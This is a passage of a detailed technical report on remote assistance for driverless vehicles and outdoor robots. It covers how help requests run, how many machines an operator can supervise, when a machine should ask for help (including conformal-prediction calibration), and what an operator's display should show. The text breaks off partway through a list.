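# Remote assistance for autonomous vehicles and outdoor robots: what to show the operator, and how many machines one person can supervise

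## What remote assistance is and how one request runs

Remote assistance is information or advice that a person elsewhere gives to a vehicle or robot that continues to drive itself. Companies that run driverless taxis and trucks employ people to answer questions the onboard software handles badly, such as which lane a scatter of traffic cones closes, whether the object ahead is a rock or an empty bag, or how to get around a van parked across the road. These people work in an office, sometimes on another continent, and see the scene through the vehicle's cameras. This report calls them operators. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, calls them Remote Assistance agents, Amazon's Zoox calls them TeleGuidance tacticians, and German law uses the term "technical supervisor".

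Much of what outsiders know about remote assistance comes from company letters. In February 2026 US senator Edward Markey sent questions to makers of driverless vehicles, and Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox replied. They were fairly open about their procedures but guarded about numbers. Asked how often Aurora's trucks call for help, Interiano (2026) wrote in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that the frequency varies. Waymo and May Mobility treated the same figure as confidential. Outsiders can therefore follow a request fairly closely, as the companies describe it, but can mostly only guess how often each step goes wrong.

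The automated driving system, or ADS, is the hardware and software that do all the driving while a vehicle runs driverless. Most of the vocabulary comes from SAE International's *J3016* (2021), an engineering standard whose terms regulators and companies often use. In that standard, driving includes steering, speed control, and detecting, recognising and classifying whatever is on the road. Engineers design each ADS for certain conditions, called its operational design domain, such as a mapped district in fair weather. When a trip cannot or should not continue, the vehicle seeks a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash. It may stop on a shoulder, at a depot, or in its current lane. A robotaxi's ADS must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without human help.

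Situation awareness is the human factors term for seeing what is in a scene, understanding it, and predicting what will happen next. A driver builds it up while driving, but an operator who opens the video feed of a stopped car starts with none and has to build it using only the request context, which is everything the interface shows about that request.

### Assisting, driving and the stop button

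SAE International defines remote assistance as help given to a vehicle so that the trip can continue when the automated driving system (ADS) meets a situation it cannot manage. In one of the standard's two examples, the operator supplies a new path around unannounced roadworks. In the other, the operator looks through the cameras at an object that has stopped the car, sees that it is an empty bag, and tells the car to proceed. Choosing destinations or departure times is dispatching, even if the same person does it. Remote driving is doing some or all of the steering, braking, accelerating and gear shifting from a distance in real time.

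J3016 has no entry for remote monitoring, although research taxonomies often list it as a third kind of work, in which a person observes and assesses the data a vehicle sends. Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026) compared these taxonomies in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* and included monitoring in the other two, arguing that a person can only monitor *for* something and must know what to detect and how to react. SAE International does distinguish monitoring from receptivity, since someone who notices a telephone ringing was not necessarily monitoring it.

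Shi and colleagues distinguish assistance from driving by the stage at which the vehicle uses the operator's input. They split the work of the ADS into sensing, planning and acting. The operator is assisting if the input goes to sensing or planning, and driving if it goes straight to the controllers or actuators. An operator could even turn a steering wheel to indicate that the car may ignore a shadow which the ADS has classified as an obstacle. This would still be assistance, provided the software treats the movement as a hint about the scene and never as a steering command. The criterion is clear, but applying it requires knowledge of the vehicle's software.

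Definitions of remote assistance differ on whether it includes an operator who watches the video and presses a stop button when something looks wrong. Shi and colleagues would allow this as assistance that the operator initiates, so long as the command passes through the planning stage. Their example is an operator who deactivates a vehicle with a defect. Other researchers in their review class such commands as "remote intervention", separate from both remote assistance and remote driving. The British standards body, BSI (2023), counts anyone who monitors the road with a view to immediate, safety-critical intervention as a remote driver, and excludes such interventions from remote assistance. The 2022 edition of its definition had no monitoring clause.

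The dispute is about responsibility. In 2023 an industry group, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), issued a best practice to clear up the confusion. Aurora, which led the work, repeated its central claim to Markey, that assistance cannot perform safety-critical functions because the ADS alone determines how to act on a suggestion. The safety engineer Phil Koopman, in *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, calls this inference false. SAE International's own definition of driving includes deciding what an object is or what colour a traffic light shows, and the operator in the empty-bag example makes the first kind of decision. Koopman also argues that the ADS's right to refuse advice does not settle the matter, because the vehicle sent the question when its software could not answer it, and there was no reason to ask if the answer could not change what the car does.

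Koopman's argument is stronger, at least on consequences, because an operator's answer can send a car into a junction even when there was no hurry to give it. The companies are right that remote assistants are not there to prevent a collision in the next half second, and a service that needed them to do so would be remote driving. Shi and colleagues, some of whom work for the car supplier Valeo, acknowledge that when an operator declares an area drivable where the ADS had detected an object, the ADS may disregard that object, and its collision avoidance is no longer reliable there. They hold that the operator must watch continuously for that stretch. DGITM (2024), the French transport directorate, says that if a system relies on remote intervention to operate safely, the developer must include that intervention in the safety demonstration.

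### From a blocked lane to moving again

The AVSC guidance gives the example of a driverless car that comes up behind construction equipment in its lane. Workers have sprayed temporary lines that lead onto the shoulder, where the car is not normally allowed to drive. AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* repeats the example.

**Detecting the problem.** The ADS has to recognize that the scene is unusual. If it classifies the equipment as a slow vehicle or misses the sprayed lines, it sends no request, and in a service where operators respond only to requests, no one checks the scene. Koopman told AutoVision News that frequent calls for help might be a financial concern, but the safety problem is a car that fails to call when it should.

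**Slowing or stopping.** Motional's cars typically stop or creep before they send a request. Waymo's ADS keeps driving and making decisions while it waits. Waymo told Markey that some requests go out even when the ADS could confidently proceed, a wider use of assistance than SAE International's definition covers. Stopping can also be risky. In *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) cite their earlier simulations of a remotely driven car that loses its connection and brakes in a straight line on an urban road. They judged this unsafe, under their assumptions, when another vehicle was following behind. In a 2025 letter permitting Zoox to run a demonstration service, NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, required a report whenever a vehicle stood in a travel lane for more than two minutes and could not proceed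 without outside help.

Moving off too early can be far worse. Koopman's *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* describes how a Cruise robotaxi struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and sent an alert to its operations centre. It then began to pull over without waiting for a reply, dragging the pedestrian, who was trapped underneath.

**Sending the request.** A request lasts from the moment the machine sends it until an operator answers or the machine withdraws it. The car behind the digger sends camera images, other sensor data and a question. A Motional car also sends a proposed plan, which might be to follow the sprayed lines over the shoulder. The mobile network can slow down or fail at this point. Waymo put the median one-way delay at about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. Markey had also asked for the worst-case delay, but Waymo didn't provide it.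 All the companies that discussed a lost connection wrote that the vehicle can bring itself to a safe state. This mostly addresses the safety of the stop, but the stopped vehicle can still hold up the traffic behind it.

**Finding an operator.** Software assigns the request to someone who is free. At Waymo that person must also be certified for that type of request, since checking whether a cabin is clean and suggesting a path around an obstacle require different training. If nobody suitable is free, the car waits. Zoox tracks how busy its operators are and, if necessary, calls in more of them, moves sessions to another centre or takes robotaxis out of service.

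**Taking in the scene.** The operator now has to gain situation awareness quickly through a screen. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes live feeds from the exterior cameras, a three-dimensional picture of what the ADS has detected, and a rewind function for the moments before the call. For the blocked lane, the operator needs to know whether the sprayed lines rejoin the road and whether somebody is standing behind the digger. The cameras may not cover that spot, and the picture may be out of date by the time the operator has understood it.

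The operator can answer a request with a yes or no, a choice between lanes or a drawn path, and the answer can be wrong. Koopman reports that in January 2024 a Waymo car ran a red light following an operator's incorrect command. A moped rider who had a green light fell and slid, but nobody reported an injury. Two years later, a robotaxi in Austin sent an operator in Michigan a request to confirm whether the vehicle ahead was a school bus with active signals. According to Koopman (2026), the operator answered no, and the car drove past a stopped bus whose red lights were on.

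**Checking the advice.** The ADS compares the advice with its current sensor data. May Mobility's system can reject, adjust or delay a suggestion. A Waymo video shows a car holding back from a suggested route because a cyclist is about to cross it. This check is good at detecting obstacles, but it helps much less when the operator misreads a rule or signal that the ADS needed help interpreting, as in the Austin case, where no obstacle blocked the car's path past the bus.

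**Moving, and closing the request.** The car follows the lines over the shoulder, rejoins its lane and goes on alone. Brettin and colleagues worry that the connection could drop while the car is among the roadworks, outside the conditions its engineers designed the ADS for. The operator could then no longer guide the car, and the ADS might be unable to stop it properly. They want developers to permit remote help only where the vehicle can still reach an adequate minimal risk condition by itself. This rule is demanding because roadworks are where operators are most useful.

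Waymo told Markey that its ADS resolves the "vast majority" of requests before an operator answers, but gave no figure. Perhaps the obstruction has moved, or a few more seconds of sensor data were enough. If Waymo's description is right, operators spend part of their day trying to understand scenes that the vehicle handles before they can respond.

### A common pool or a team that watches

Waymo's letter to Markey describes a pool of operators who "do not continuously monitor a vehicle or set of vehicles". An operator sees a car when a request arrives, typically deals with it in seconds, and returns to the pool to wait for a different car. The arrangement in Tesla's letter looks similar. Its operators watch a queue of requests and cannot connect to a vehicle unless the software assigns it to them. In SAE International's terms, operators in both arrangements are closer to being receptive than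 to monitoring.

Zoox described a different arrangement, though not quite consistently. It wrote in its letter that its team "monitors the robotaxis in our fleet" and gives guidance on request, but also that operators are not "in the loop" until a request reaches them. Zoox may mean that the team monitors positions and faults across the fleet and looks at a single car's surroundings only when that car sends a request. NHTSA required more than that in its permission, which ran to August 2026. A trained assistant had to be on duty, attentive at all times and prepared to make each vehicle stop, remain stopped or pull over. NHTSA called this person a remote assistant, but under the British definition the same duty comes close to remote driving.

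Koopman distinguishes the two arrangements by who must notice the problem. A supervisor must notice it and step in, whereas a decider has no duty until the machine notices the problem and asks a question, which the decider must then answer carefully. German law is closer to the decider arrangement. As Shi and colleagues read it, the technical supervisor need not watch continuously but must act when the vehicle requests support.

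"One person supervises forty vehicles" can mean that an operator looks after forty particular vehicles, or that a pool has one operator on duty for every forty vehicles on the road. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives about 70 operators for a fleet of 3,000, or about 43 vehicles per operator, but no operator is assigned 43 particular cars. In a pool, an operator's workload depends on how often requests arrive and how long each one takes, so with a more reliable ADS, the same operator could serve a hundred vehicles and be less busy than before.

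On a team that watches, one person has to keep all forty cars in view. An operator who gave each car's video three seconds would take two minutes to return to the first one, long enough for a car to get into serious trouble. Fewer requests do not reduce this work and may make it harder, because people watch poorly when almost nothing happens. Koopman lists slow reactions after long inactivity among the known hazards of remote supervision. Unlike a pool, a team that watches has a chance of catching a car that needs help but fails to ask, and the operator who takes a request may already know what led up to it. Experiments are needed to find out whether one person can provide either benefit across forty vehicles, because this cannot be determined from a staffing ratio alone.

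### Delivery robots, farm machines and inspection robots

Remote assistance has the same parts outside road traffic. Brettin and colleagues take their general scheme from robotics, where a remotely operated system consists of an operator interface, a communication link and a robot. Koopman uses robotaxis only as an example and expects the roles of supervisor and decider to apply to nearly all machines of this kind. A delivery robot at a broken kerb, a driverless tractor at a fallen branch and an inspection robot at a closed gate all follow the steps described above, from detecting the problem to testing the answer, though the setting affects how serious each failure is.

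| Machine | Speed | Terrain | Bystanders | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless car or truck | Up to motorway speed | Paved, marked, partly mapped | Other drivers, cyclists, pedestrians | Blocked traffic, risk of a rear-end crash, stranded passengers |
| Pavement delivery robot | About walking pace | Kerbs, steps, crossings | Pedestrians at arm's length | A late delivery; a blocked path for a wheelchair user |
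| Farm machine | Usually slow | Mud, slopes, standing crops | Few, and mostly farm workers | Lost working hours, serious if rain is coming |
| Inspection robot on an industrial site | Usually slow | Stairs, gratings, pipes | Mostly trained staff | Often small, unless the battery runs low or an alarm prompted the visit |

Stopping works better for most slow machines than it does for a car. A tractor that halts in an empty field endangers nobody and can wait some minutes for an operator, so its owner can set it to request help early and often. But a delivery robot that stops halfway over a pedestrian crossing is in much the same position as the car behind the digger, and a legged robot on a staircase may have no stable way to stand still. On a road, the operator mostly has to judge rules and other people's intentions, which a camera image conveys fairly well. In a field, the operator may have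 to judge whether the ground will bear the machine's weight, which is hard to tell from video.

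## Deciding when a machine should ask for help

A tractor in an empty field can ask for help freely, but a robotaxi that asked as often would hold up traffic and overload its operators. If it seldom asked, it would eventually act on a scene it had misread. Engineers therefore have to decide in advance which conditions trigger a request. The companies that replied to Markey described some of these conditions, but none gave the threshold or time limit its vehicles use, so it is easier to learn from robotics research how the decision is made.

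### What sets off a request

Company documents and research papers describe six main triggers:

- The machine makes no progress for a set time. Samineni, Thorpe and colleagues (2026), in *When to Ask for Help*, describe an off-road rover that considers a request once its prospects of moving on have stayed poor for two seconds. Under the scheme in *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025), a vehicle also sends a request automatically if it starts a manoeuvre towards a minimal risk condition while nobody is watching.
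- The software has low confidence in a classification, such as whether the object ahead is a rock or an empty bag.
- Several plans look plausible, such as passing a group of cones on the left or on the right.
- The way forward leads out of the permitted operating area, or beyond what the maker has approved. According to May Mobility's letter to Markey, its operators can approve a proposal that takes the vehicle outside its "pre-approved driving behavior".
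- Only a human may waive the rule that stands in the way. The example in *Guiding, not Driving* (2025) is a car that must cross a continuous line to get round an animal.
- The machine could proceed anyway, but asks for a confirmation check. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, yet occasionally ask an operator to confirm the choice.

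A car stuck behind an animal may have identified it correctly and found a safe way round, but still ask for help because it lacks permission to proceed. Better cameras will not prevent such requests. Confirmation checks go beyond SAE International's definition of remote assistance, but there is a case for them. Brettin and colleagues argue that a situation the automated driving system cannot manage could already involve unreasonable risk, so waiting until then to ask could be too late.

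Low confidence alone is a weak trigger for a help request. In the campus field study in *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025), researchers put a puddle with leaves in a robot's path because the reflections could confuse a vision system, even though the robot could safely continue. High confidence can mislead too. In the laboratory tests in *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (2026), a model's confidence about what it saw accounted for only about 9% of the variation in geometric risk. A robot can be sure that an object is a chair and still misjudge its position.

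For *Toward the Design of a Tele-assistance User Interface for Autonomous Vehicles*, Tener and Lanir (2023) interviewed 14 experts about the situations in which driverless cars would need a remote human. Obstacles came up most often, with 40 mentions, followed by road infrastructure such as roadworks and broken lights (35), technical faults (32) and weather (22). Rules and regulations came last with 11. These are counts of what experts thought of in an interview, and may differ a good deal from what cars meet on the road.

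### When a request is worth its cost

A simple rule compares the expected loss from going ahead with the expected loss from asking. Let *p* be the machine's chance of error, *q* the operator's chance of error, *L* the loss from an error and *c* the cost of asking and waiting. Going ahead alone costs *p* × *L* on average. Asking costs *q* × *L* + *c*, since the operator may also be wrong. The machine should therefore ask when

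(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *c*.

Suppose that *L* is 1,000, *c* is 5 in the same units, and *q* is 0.5%. If the machine's chance of error is 2%, asking reduces the expected loss by (0.02 − 0.005) × 1,000 = 15, which exceeds 5, so the machine should ask. If its chance of error is 0.8%, asking reduces the expected loss by only 3, so the machine should go ahead even though the operator is still more reliable. The break-even point is *q* + *c*/*L*, which is 1% here.

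The threshold depends heavily on what could go wrong. If an error would cause a loss of 10,000 instead of 1,000, the machine with a 0.8% chance of error should ask, because asking now saves 30 on average. If a company used one confidence threshold for both plastic bags and school buses, its machines would ask too often about bags or too rarely about buses.

The rule's most serious omission is that *c* rises when operators are busy, as Waymo found when a power cut in San Francisco caused a spike in confirmation checks. If a queue pushes *c* from 5 to 20, the break-even point moves from 1% to 2.5%, and the machine with a 2% chance of error should no longer ask. Every request also delays the machines behind it, which the asking machine's calculation leaves out. Software could raise the threshold as the queue grows and drop confirmation checks first. But the events that fill a queue, such as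 floods and power cuts, probably also make the machines more likely to be wrong. Beyond some point it is safer to take vehicles off the road than to let them ask less.

*q* also varies with the type of request. Glare or a parked lorry that hides part of the scene from the software may hide it from the operator too, so the operator's average error rate understates the error rate on the hardest questions. In the Austin school bus case, for instance, the car asked and the operator's answer was wrong. A company needs a separate *q* for each type of request, measured under normal working conditions.

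The rule also compares only two choices, but a car can often creep forward for a better view or wait for the obstruction to move. It leaves out the value of what the machine learns from help, although Motional's letter describes using operator-reviewed plans as training data so that later cars need less help. And it hardly applies to permissions, because if the law reserves a decision for a human, the car must ask however low its chance of error.

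### Calibrating the machine's uncertainty

To use the rule, a machine needs a reliable estimate of how likely it is to be wrong. A neural network's confidence score is a poor substitute, because the score may be 95% for answers that are right only 80% of the time. Calibration corrects for this using examples with known answers.

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, introduced a method called KnowNo for robots whose next step a large language model chooses. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns unreliable scores into a set of options with a known error rate. The robot keeps every option it cannot rule out at that rate, and asks if more than one remains. Their robots worked at tables and in an office kitchen, but the same steps would apply to a car facing a blocked lane:

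1. Engineers collect 400 scenes at random from the conditions in which the machine will work, and label the correct plan in each.
2. The model scores several possible plans for every scene, plus "an option not listed here". The engineers record one minus the score of the correct plan, which is large when the model gave the right answer little credit.
3. They choose an acceptable error rate, say 15%, and sort the 400 recorded values from small to large. They take the 341st, because 85% of 401 is 340.85, which rounds up to 341. Suppose this value is 0.88.
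4. In a new scene, the machine keeps every plan with a score of at least 1 − 0.88 = 0.12.
5. If one plan remains, the machine carries it out. If several remain, it asks the operator to choose among them.

Suppose the model gives 0.55 to passing the cones on the left, 0.30 to passing on the right, 0.10 to waiting and 0.05 to something else. Only the first two plans exceed the 0.12 threshold, so the car asks for help and the operator compares two plans instead of four. If passing on the left had scored 0.91, the other plans would have totaled 0.09, so none could have reached the threshold and the car would have gone left without asking.

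The method works because of a simple fact about ranks. If the new scene comes from the same source as the 400, its value is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the sorted order. The chance that it falls no higher than the 341st value is therefore at least 341/401, or just over 85%, and whenever it does, the correct plan is in the set. Nothing here requires the model's scores to be accurate. (Ren and colleagues adjust the threshold slightly, so that they can be 99% confident of the promised rate with the particular 400 scenes they collected.)

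When the model is poor, the robot has to ask for help more often to meet the same success target. In the kitchen tasks, with a target of 85%, KnowNo produced a correct plan in 87% of trials, against 62% without help, but the robot asked in 67% of trials. When Ren and colleagues tested the planner with GPT-3.5, whose scores were biased towards certain answer letters, it still met the target but asked 86% of the time. In a sorting task with several steps and a target of only 75%, the robot asked at least once in 92% of trials. The researchers made their instructions ambiguous on purpose, so these rates would not carry over to a street, but they show that limiting errors does not limit the operators' workload.

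Road vehicles would need far lower error rates, and therefore more data. With 400 labelled scenes, the lowest error rate the method can guarantee is 1/401, or about 0.25%. If the target is set lower, the method keeps every option and always asks for help. A rate of 0.1% takes at least 999 labelled scenes. The guarantee is an average over all scenes, so if 0.5% of them involved stopped school buses, a car could get every one of those wrong and still meet a 99% target.

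KnowNo's guarantee also assumes that the human answers correctly, the model receives an accurate description of the objects present, and the robot can carry out any plan it chooses. The last assumption failed fairly often in the kitchen, where the plan was correct in 87% of trials but the task succeeded in 76%.

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) addresses that gap. The robot arm in the study generates ten possible movements, predicts where each would lead and describes the outcomes in words. A vision-language model, which handles both images and text, scores the distinct outcomes along with "none of the above", and conformal prediction selects which to keep. If one predicted outcome remains, the robot acts, and if several remain, it asks a question. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take over the arm and correct the movement. In the second case,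 a vehicle would ask which side of the cones to take, and in the third, it would report that it cannot get past them.

In two tasks with a real arm, this approach needed human input for 5% to 6% of the steps. A rival method, which called for help whenever several copies of the control software disagreed, needed it for 16% of the steps in one task and 26% in the other. But Yuan and colleagues counted each question as a single step of human effort. That may be fair for someone standing beside the robot, but a remote operator must first take in the scene. The team also found that prompting the model to reason step by step before scoring could make it rate nearly every case as ambiguous and ask a question.

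Two navigation papers from late 2026 use conformal prediction to control the robot's own behavior. *CPNav* (2026) uses prediction sets to guide the movements of a robot searching for an object in an unfamiliar place. The robot in *CovNav* (2026) switches from quick answers to slower reasoning when it is uncertain. This suggests that a vehicle could try slower reasoning before calling a remote operator, provided it can wait somewhere safe.

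### Asking for help off-road

It is hard to ensure that future outdoor scenes will resemble the calibration set. Four hundred scenes from a dry summer are a poor guide to low winter sun on a wet road. *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination* warns that changing light degrades a robot's recognition of objects in ways its safety margins cannot reflect.

The rover that Samineni and colleagues tested on rough ground gets help from a drone that can fly over and map the spot. It decides when to ask without conformal prediction, using a test that would also suit a human helper. The rover's software generates 128 possible paths for the next four seconds and estimates each path's chance of avoiding a collision. The navigation score is the average of these chances, with paths that go nowhere useful counted as zero. If the score stays below 0.20 for two seconds, the software checks whether an answer would help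 by recalculating the score twice, once as if the uncertain patches were clear and once as if they were solid.

Suppose every path crosses two patches of vegetation, each with a 60% chance of being solid. The score is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If the operator answers that both patches are clear, the software gives each a 5% chance of being solid. That would raise the score to about 0.90, so the question is worth asking. If a rock face blocked every path behind the vegetation, neither answer would raise the score much, so the rover would send no request. Uncertainty about ground the rover does not need to cross also has no effect, even if it is large.

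The test is optimistic, as its designers acknowledge, because it is based on the best possible answer, regardless of how likely that answer is. The decision rule above would discount the gain from a clear patch by the chance that it is solid.

In simulation, the rover reached its goal in 178 of 180 trials with this system and in 167 without help. All of the gain came from the longest route, where successes rose from 48 to 60 out of 60. The shortest route had no failures either way, and successes on the middle one fell from 59 to 58. The drone flew for about 32 seconds per successful trip, compared with 256 when it mapped continuously. The simulated drone always returned a perfect map, which is equivalent to setting *q* to zero. Selective requests saved flying time, but Samineni and colleagues did not compare their test with a plain uncertainty threshold, so it is unclear how much of the saving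 came from the test itself.

The field trials covered about two kilometres of hilly, overgrown ground. The rover sent eight requests, but network faults lost two of them. It was able to continue after each of the six maps that arrived.

### What the companies' figures leave out

Waymo says its ADS resolves the "vast majority" of requests before an operator answers, which suggests that its cars ask early. The off-road rover waits two seconds to see whether a difficulty passes, whereas a Waymo car apparently sends the request and withdraws it if the difficulty passes. Asking early lets the operator start sooner, which is useful in moving traffic, but it wastes some effort.

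The statement does not specify how often the cars request help. If 90% of requests resolve themselves, a car that sends ten requests per 1,000 miles needs one answer over that distance, and a car that sends a thousand needs a hundred. Both rates would fit Waymo's description. Waymo adds in its letter that requests per mile have fallen "materially" over time, but gives neither a starting nor a current rate.

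Motional reported that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by March 2026. The company credits better lane changing and avoidance, which is plausible, but these percentages don't show how the total number of interactions changed. For example, the cars might have had 100 interactions over some distance in 2022, 90 of them about obstacles. If the other 10 stayed the same while obstacles fell to 6% of the total, the cars would now need help about 11 times over the same distance. If the total stayed at 100, 6 interactions would be about obstacles and 94 about other things, and the operators would be as busy as before.

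In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey complained that all seven companies had refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help, which it called key information about their true level of autonomy. May Mobility had objected that companies do not measure requests in a standard way, so the numbers could mislead. The objection has some merit, since a company can lower its rate by letting its cars take more chances. The better remedy would be to publish more detail: requests per 1,000 miles for each trigger, the share that operators answered, and the share of answers that changed what the vehicle did. Markey had also asked for the last of these. If operators almost always confirm what the car was about to do, most of those requests may not be worth making. Even these numbers would miss cases where a car should have asked for help but did not, because a log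 of requests does not include them. To find them, a company has to search its crash reports and recordings of ordinary driving.

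## Choosing the information an operator needs

When a machine requests help, the operator has seconds to learn what a driver would have picked up over several minutes. A driver who stops behind a lorry has seen it brake, heard whether its engine is still running and passed the sign with the parking rules, while the operator starts with only a view of the back of the lorry. More cameras can show more of the current scene but not what happened earlier, and each extra view takes time to read.

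Mutzenich (2022) notes in *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators* that an operator who joins a scene partway through has no memory of it, cannot feel the vehicle move and may hear nothing. Road noise probably gives clues to a car's speed, so Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021) removed it from the videos for their experiment in *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles* to give every viewer the same information.

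Operators can also lose track of which way the machine is facing. Mutzenich describes an operator at a 2002 robot rescue competition who turned the camera 90 degrees to the left to look at something, forgot to turn it back and drove the robot into the crowd.

The three levels of situation awareness are seeing, understanding and foreseeing. For an operator helping a robotaxi behind a lorry, seeing means noticing the lorry, its flashing hazard lights and the solid line beside it. Understanding means recognising that the lorry has stopped to make a delivery and is not waiting in a queue. Foreseeing means anticipating that the lorry driver might step out from behind the cab, or that a car might come the other way while the robotaxi is on the wrong side of the line. An operator who sees a stopped lorry but doesn't understand why it has stopped might tell the robotaxi to overtake a queue at a red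 light.

People don't seem to work through these levels in turn. Mutzenich and colleagues showed ten drivers eight road videos, stopped each video and asked what was happening and what would happen next. The drivers mixed explanation and prediction freely in their answers. Mutzenich later wrote 48 questions about 16 videos and analysed which questions people tended to get right together. The questions grouped loosely by subject (surroundings, coming hazards, driving actions and other road users) rather than by level. These four groups are a rough guide, since they accounted for only about 35% of the variation in the answers. Still, they are a reason to keep everything about the lorry in one place, including what it will probably do next, rather than lead the operator through the levels one at a time.

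### How long it takes to understand a scene

One of Mutzenich's experiments closely resembles remote assistance. She filmed short scenes from the roof of a stationary car, including coned-off roads, closed gates, dead ends and objects lying in the road. Volunteers, who could look in every direction, decided whether the car should continue, turn left, turn right or reverse. The 47 people whose data were usable took an average of 5.8 seconds to decide at a monitor and 4.7 seconds in a headset.

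These times are for fairly clear cases. The research team filmed 90 scenes and dropped 22 because the correct answer was open to dispute. The volunteers also knew the four possible answers in advance and had no other task to put aside. Waymo says its operators typically deal with a request in seconds, which is plausible for scenes like these, but operators on shift also get scenes where the correct answer is disputable.

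Harder judgements take longer. In a study by Lu and colleagues (2017), described in Mutzenich's review, participants needed between 7 and 20 seconds of video to reproduce the layout of traffic on a three-lane road, and 20 seconds or more to judge how fast the other cars were moving relative to their own. An operator may therefore know where the other vehicles are well before knowing whether it is safe to pull out.

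The time also depends on whether the machine can report why it needs help. Mutzenich cites field trials by Scholtz and colleagues (2004) with off-road vehicles that drove partly by themselves. Operators needed about 29 seconds to understand the situation when the vehicle reported that its plan had failed, and 162 seconds when it could not identify a cause. The vehicles may have failed to identify a cause mainly in the more confusing situations, so a better message would probably not have saved all of the extra 133 seconds. The gap is still large enough to make the reason for the request an obvious candidate for the top of the screen.

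A small experiment by Graf (2024), in *Far Out*, points to the same conclusion. Graf's software assigns every part of a car's camera image to a class such as road, car or sky, then redraws the scene from those classes alone. Where the redrawn scene differs from the camera image, the software has probably misclassified something, and the display puts a warning symbol beside it. Fifteen people looked at a simulated junction where roadworks had stopped the car, then answered questions about it. After seven seconds, those who saw the symbols scored 40% on average, against 10% for those who did not. After ten seconds, the scores were 80% and 38%, although Graf's discussion gives the 38% figure as 50%.

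Each of those averages comes from four or five people, so the sizes of the differences mean little. Still, giving people three more seconds to look raised their scores about as much as the symbols did. A company that can't reliably determine why its car stopped could get some of the same benefit by giving operators more time.

### What people ask for

Another way to choose what a display shows is to ask people what they would want. Graf did this in two studies, first published with Heinrich Hussmann in 2020. In the first, 18 IT professionals from the car industry sat at a driving simulator and imagined that an automated car needed help. Before the screen came on, Graf asked what they expected to see, and once it was on, which functions they would like. After the drive, they talked about their thoughts and concerns. After Graf removed duplicates, 80 requirements remained, in 12 categories.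 The requirements ranged from steering wheel angle to the type of cargo.

In the second study, ten people considered a car blocked by an obstacle at a busy four-way junction. They chose the information they would need, rated its importance from 1 to 5 and assigned it to a main screen in front of them or a second screen below it. This reduced the list to 20 requirements, some of which were whole categories from the original 80. The table gives ten of them, with averages calculated from the ratings in Graf's thesis.

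| Information | Average importance | Ratings that put it on the main screen |
|---|---|---|
| Objects and obstacles | 4.7 | 10 of 10 |
| View all around the vehicle | 4.6 | 9 of 10 |
| State of the other sensors | 4.4 | 3 of 10 |
| Vehicle speed | 4.3 | 7 of 10 |
| Risk of a collision | 4.1 | 8 of 10 |
| Problems with the vehicle or its trip | 4.0 | 6 of 10 |
| Traffic rules | 3.6 | 7 of 10 |
| Planned or suggested manoeuvres | 3.5 | 5 of 11 |
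| Weather | 2.4 | 2 of 9 |
| Task objectives, including time limits | 2.0 | 0 of 10 |

Essential information doesn't always have to be prominent. People thought it essential to know whether the sensors were working, but most were happy to find that out on the second screen. Sensor status needs space in front of the operator only when a sensor has failed, since the failure may be the whole reason for the request.

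None of the participants in either study had ever controlled an automated vehicle remotely, and they were imagining remote driving. A remote driver needs to know the car's speed and wheel angle, but an operator telling a stationary car that it may pass a lorry does not. Graf's list is a useful source of items to consider for remote assistance, but its ranking therefore needs some correction.

Tener and Lanir's interviews about when a car would need help provide part of that correction. Obstacles came first there too, but infrastructure and technical faults were close behind. A single fixed screen would not serve both of these well, because an operator judging a broken traffic light needs to see the other arms of the junction, while one dealing with a failed sensor needs to know what the car can no longer detect.

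### An order for the request context

Together, these studies support showing the operator seven items, in roughly the following order. None of the studies tested this order, so it is a starting point that a company would have to test with its own operators.

1. Why the machine asked. The reason tells the operator where to look and what kind of answer will help. "Cannot classify object" sends the operator to the object, and "needs permission to cross a solid line" to the oncoming lane. The software should offer its reason as a question to check, with the plain camera image beside it, because a badly framed question can direct attention to the wrong thing.

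2. What the machine sees. Outlines around the objects it has detected let the operator compare its picture with the camera's. If a child in the image has no outline, the operator needs to know that before approving anything. In *Tele-Traversability*, a survey of research on robots crossing rough ground, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain that a robot and its operator can reach different judgements about the same terrain because they work from different evidence. The robot has its sensors on the spot, and the operator has delayed and incomplete images.

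3. What the machine intends. Graf's raters gave planned manoeuvres a middling score, but they expected to do the driving themselves. In remote assistance the machine drives, and its plan is often exactly what the operator has to judge. A path drawn on the image also exposes misunderstandings that a sentence would hide, such as a plan to pass on the wrong side of a barrier.

4. What happened just before. A few seconds of recording can show that the lorry has only just pulled up, or that the queue ahead has started to move. Participants in a later study by Graf asked to know more about the car's initial state. Mutzenich also suggests a short replay, but cautions that in some cases a current image may be worth more. Operators should therefore be able to skip it.

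5. Location and local rules. The picture may not show whether taxis can use a bus lane at this hour, and an operator in another country may not know. One sentence with the relevant rule is probably more useful than a large map, which participants in Graf's later study found too prominent and of no help with their task. The display should also make clear which way the machine and the camera are facing.

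6. People nearby or aboard. People move, and a mistake can injure them. They can also change the meaning of a scene. Mutzenich gives the example of a crowd blocking the road: a driver might edge forward through it, but would know not to if the crowd had gathered around a casualty. Passengers matter as well, especially if one is ill or has asked to get out.

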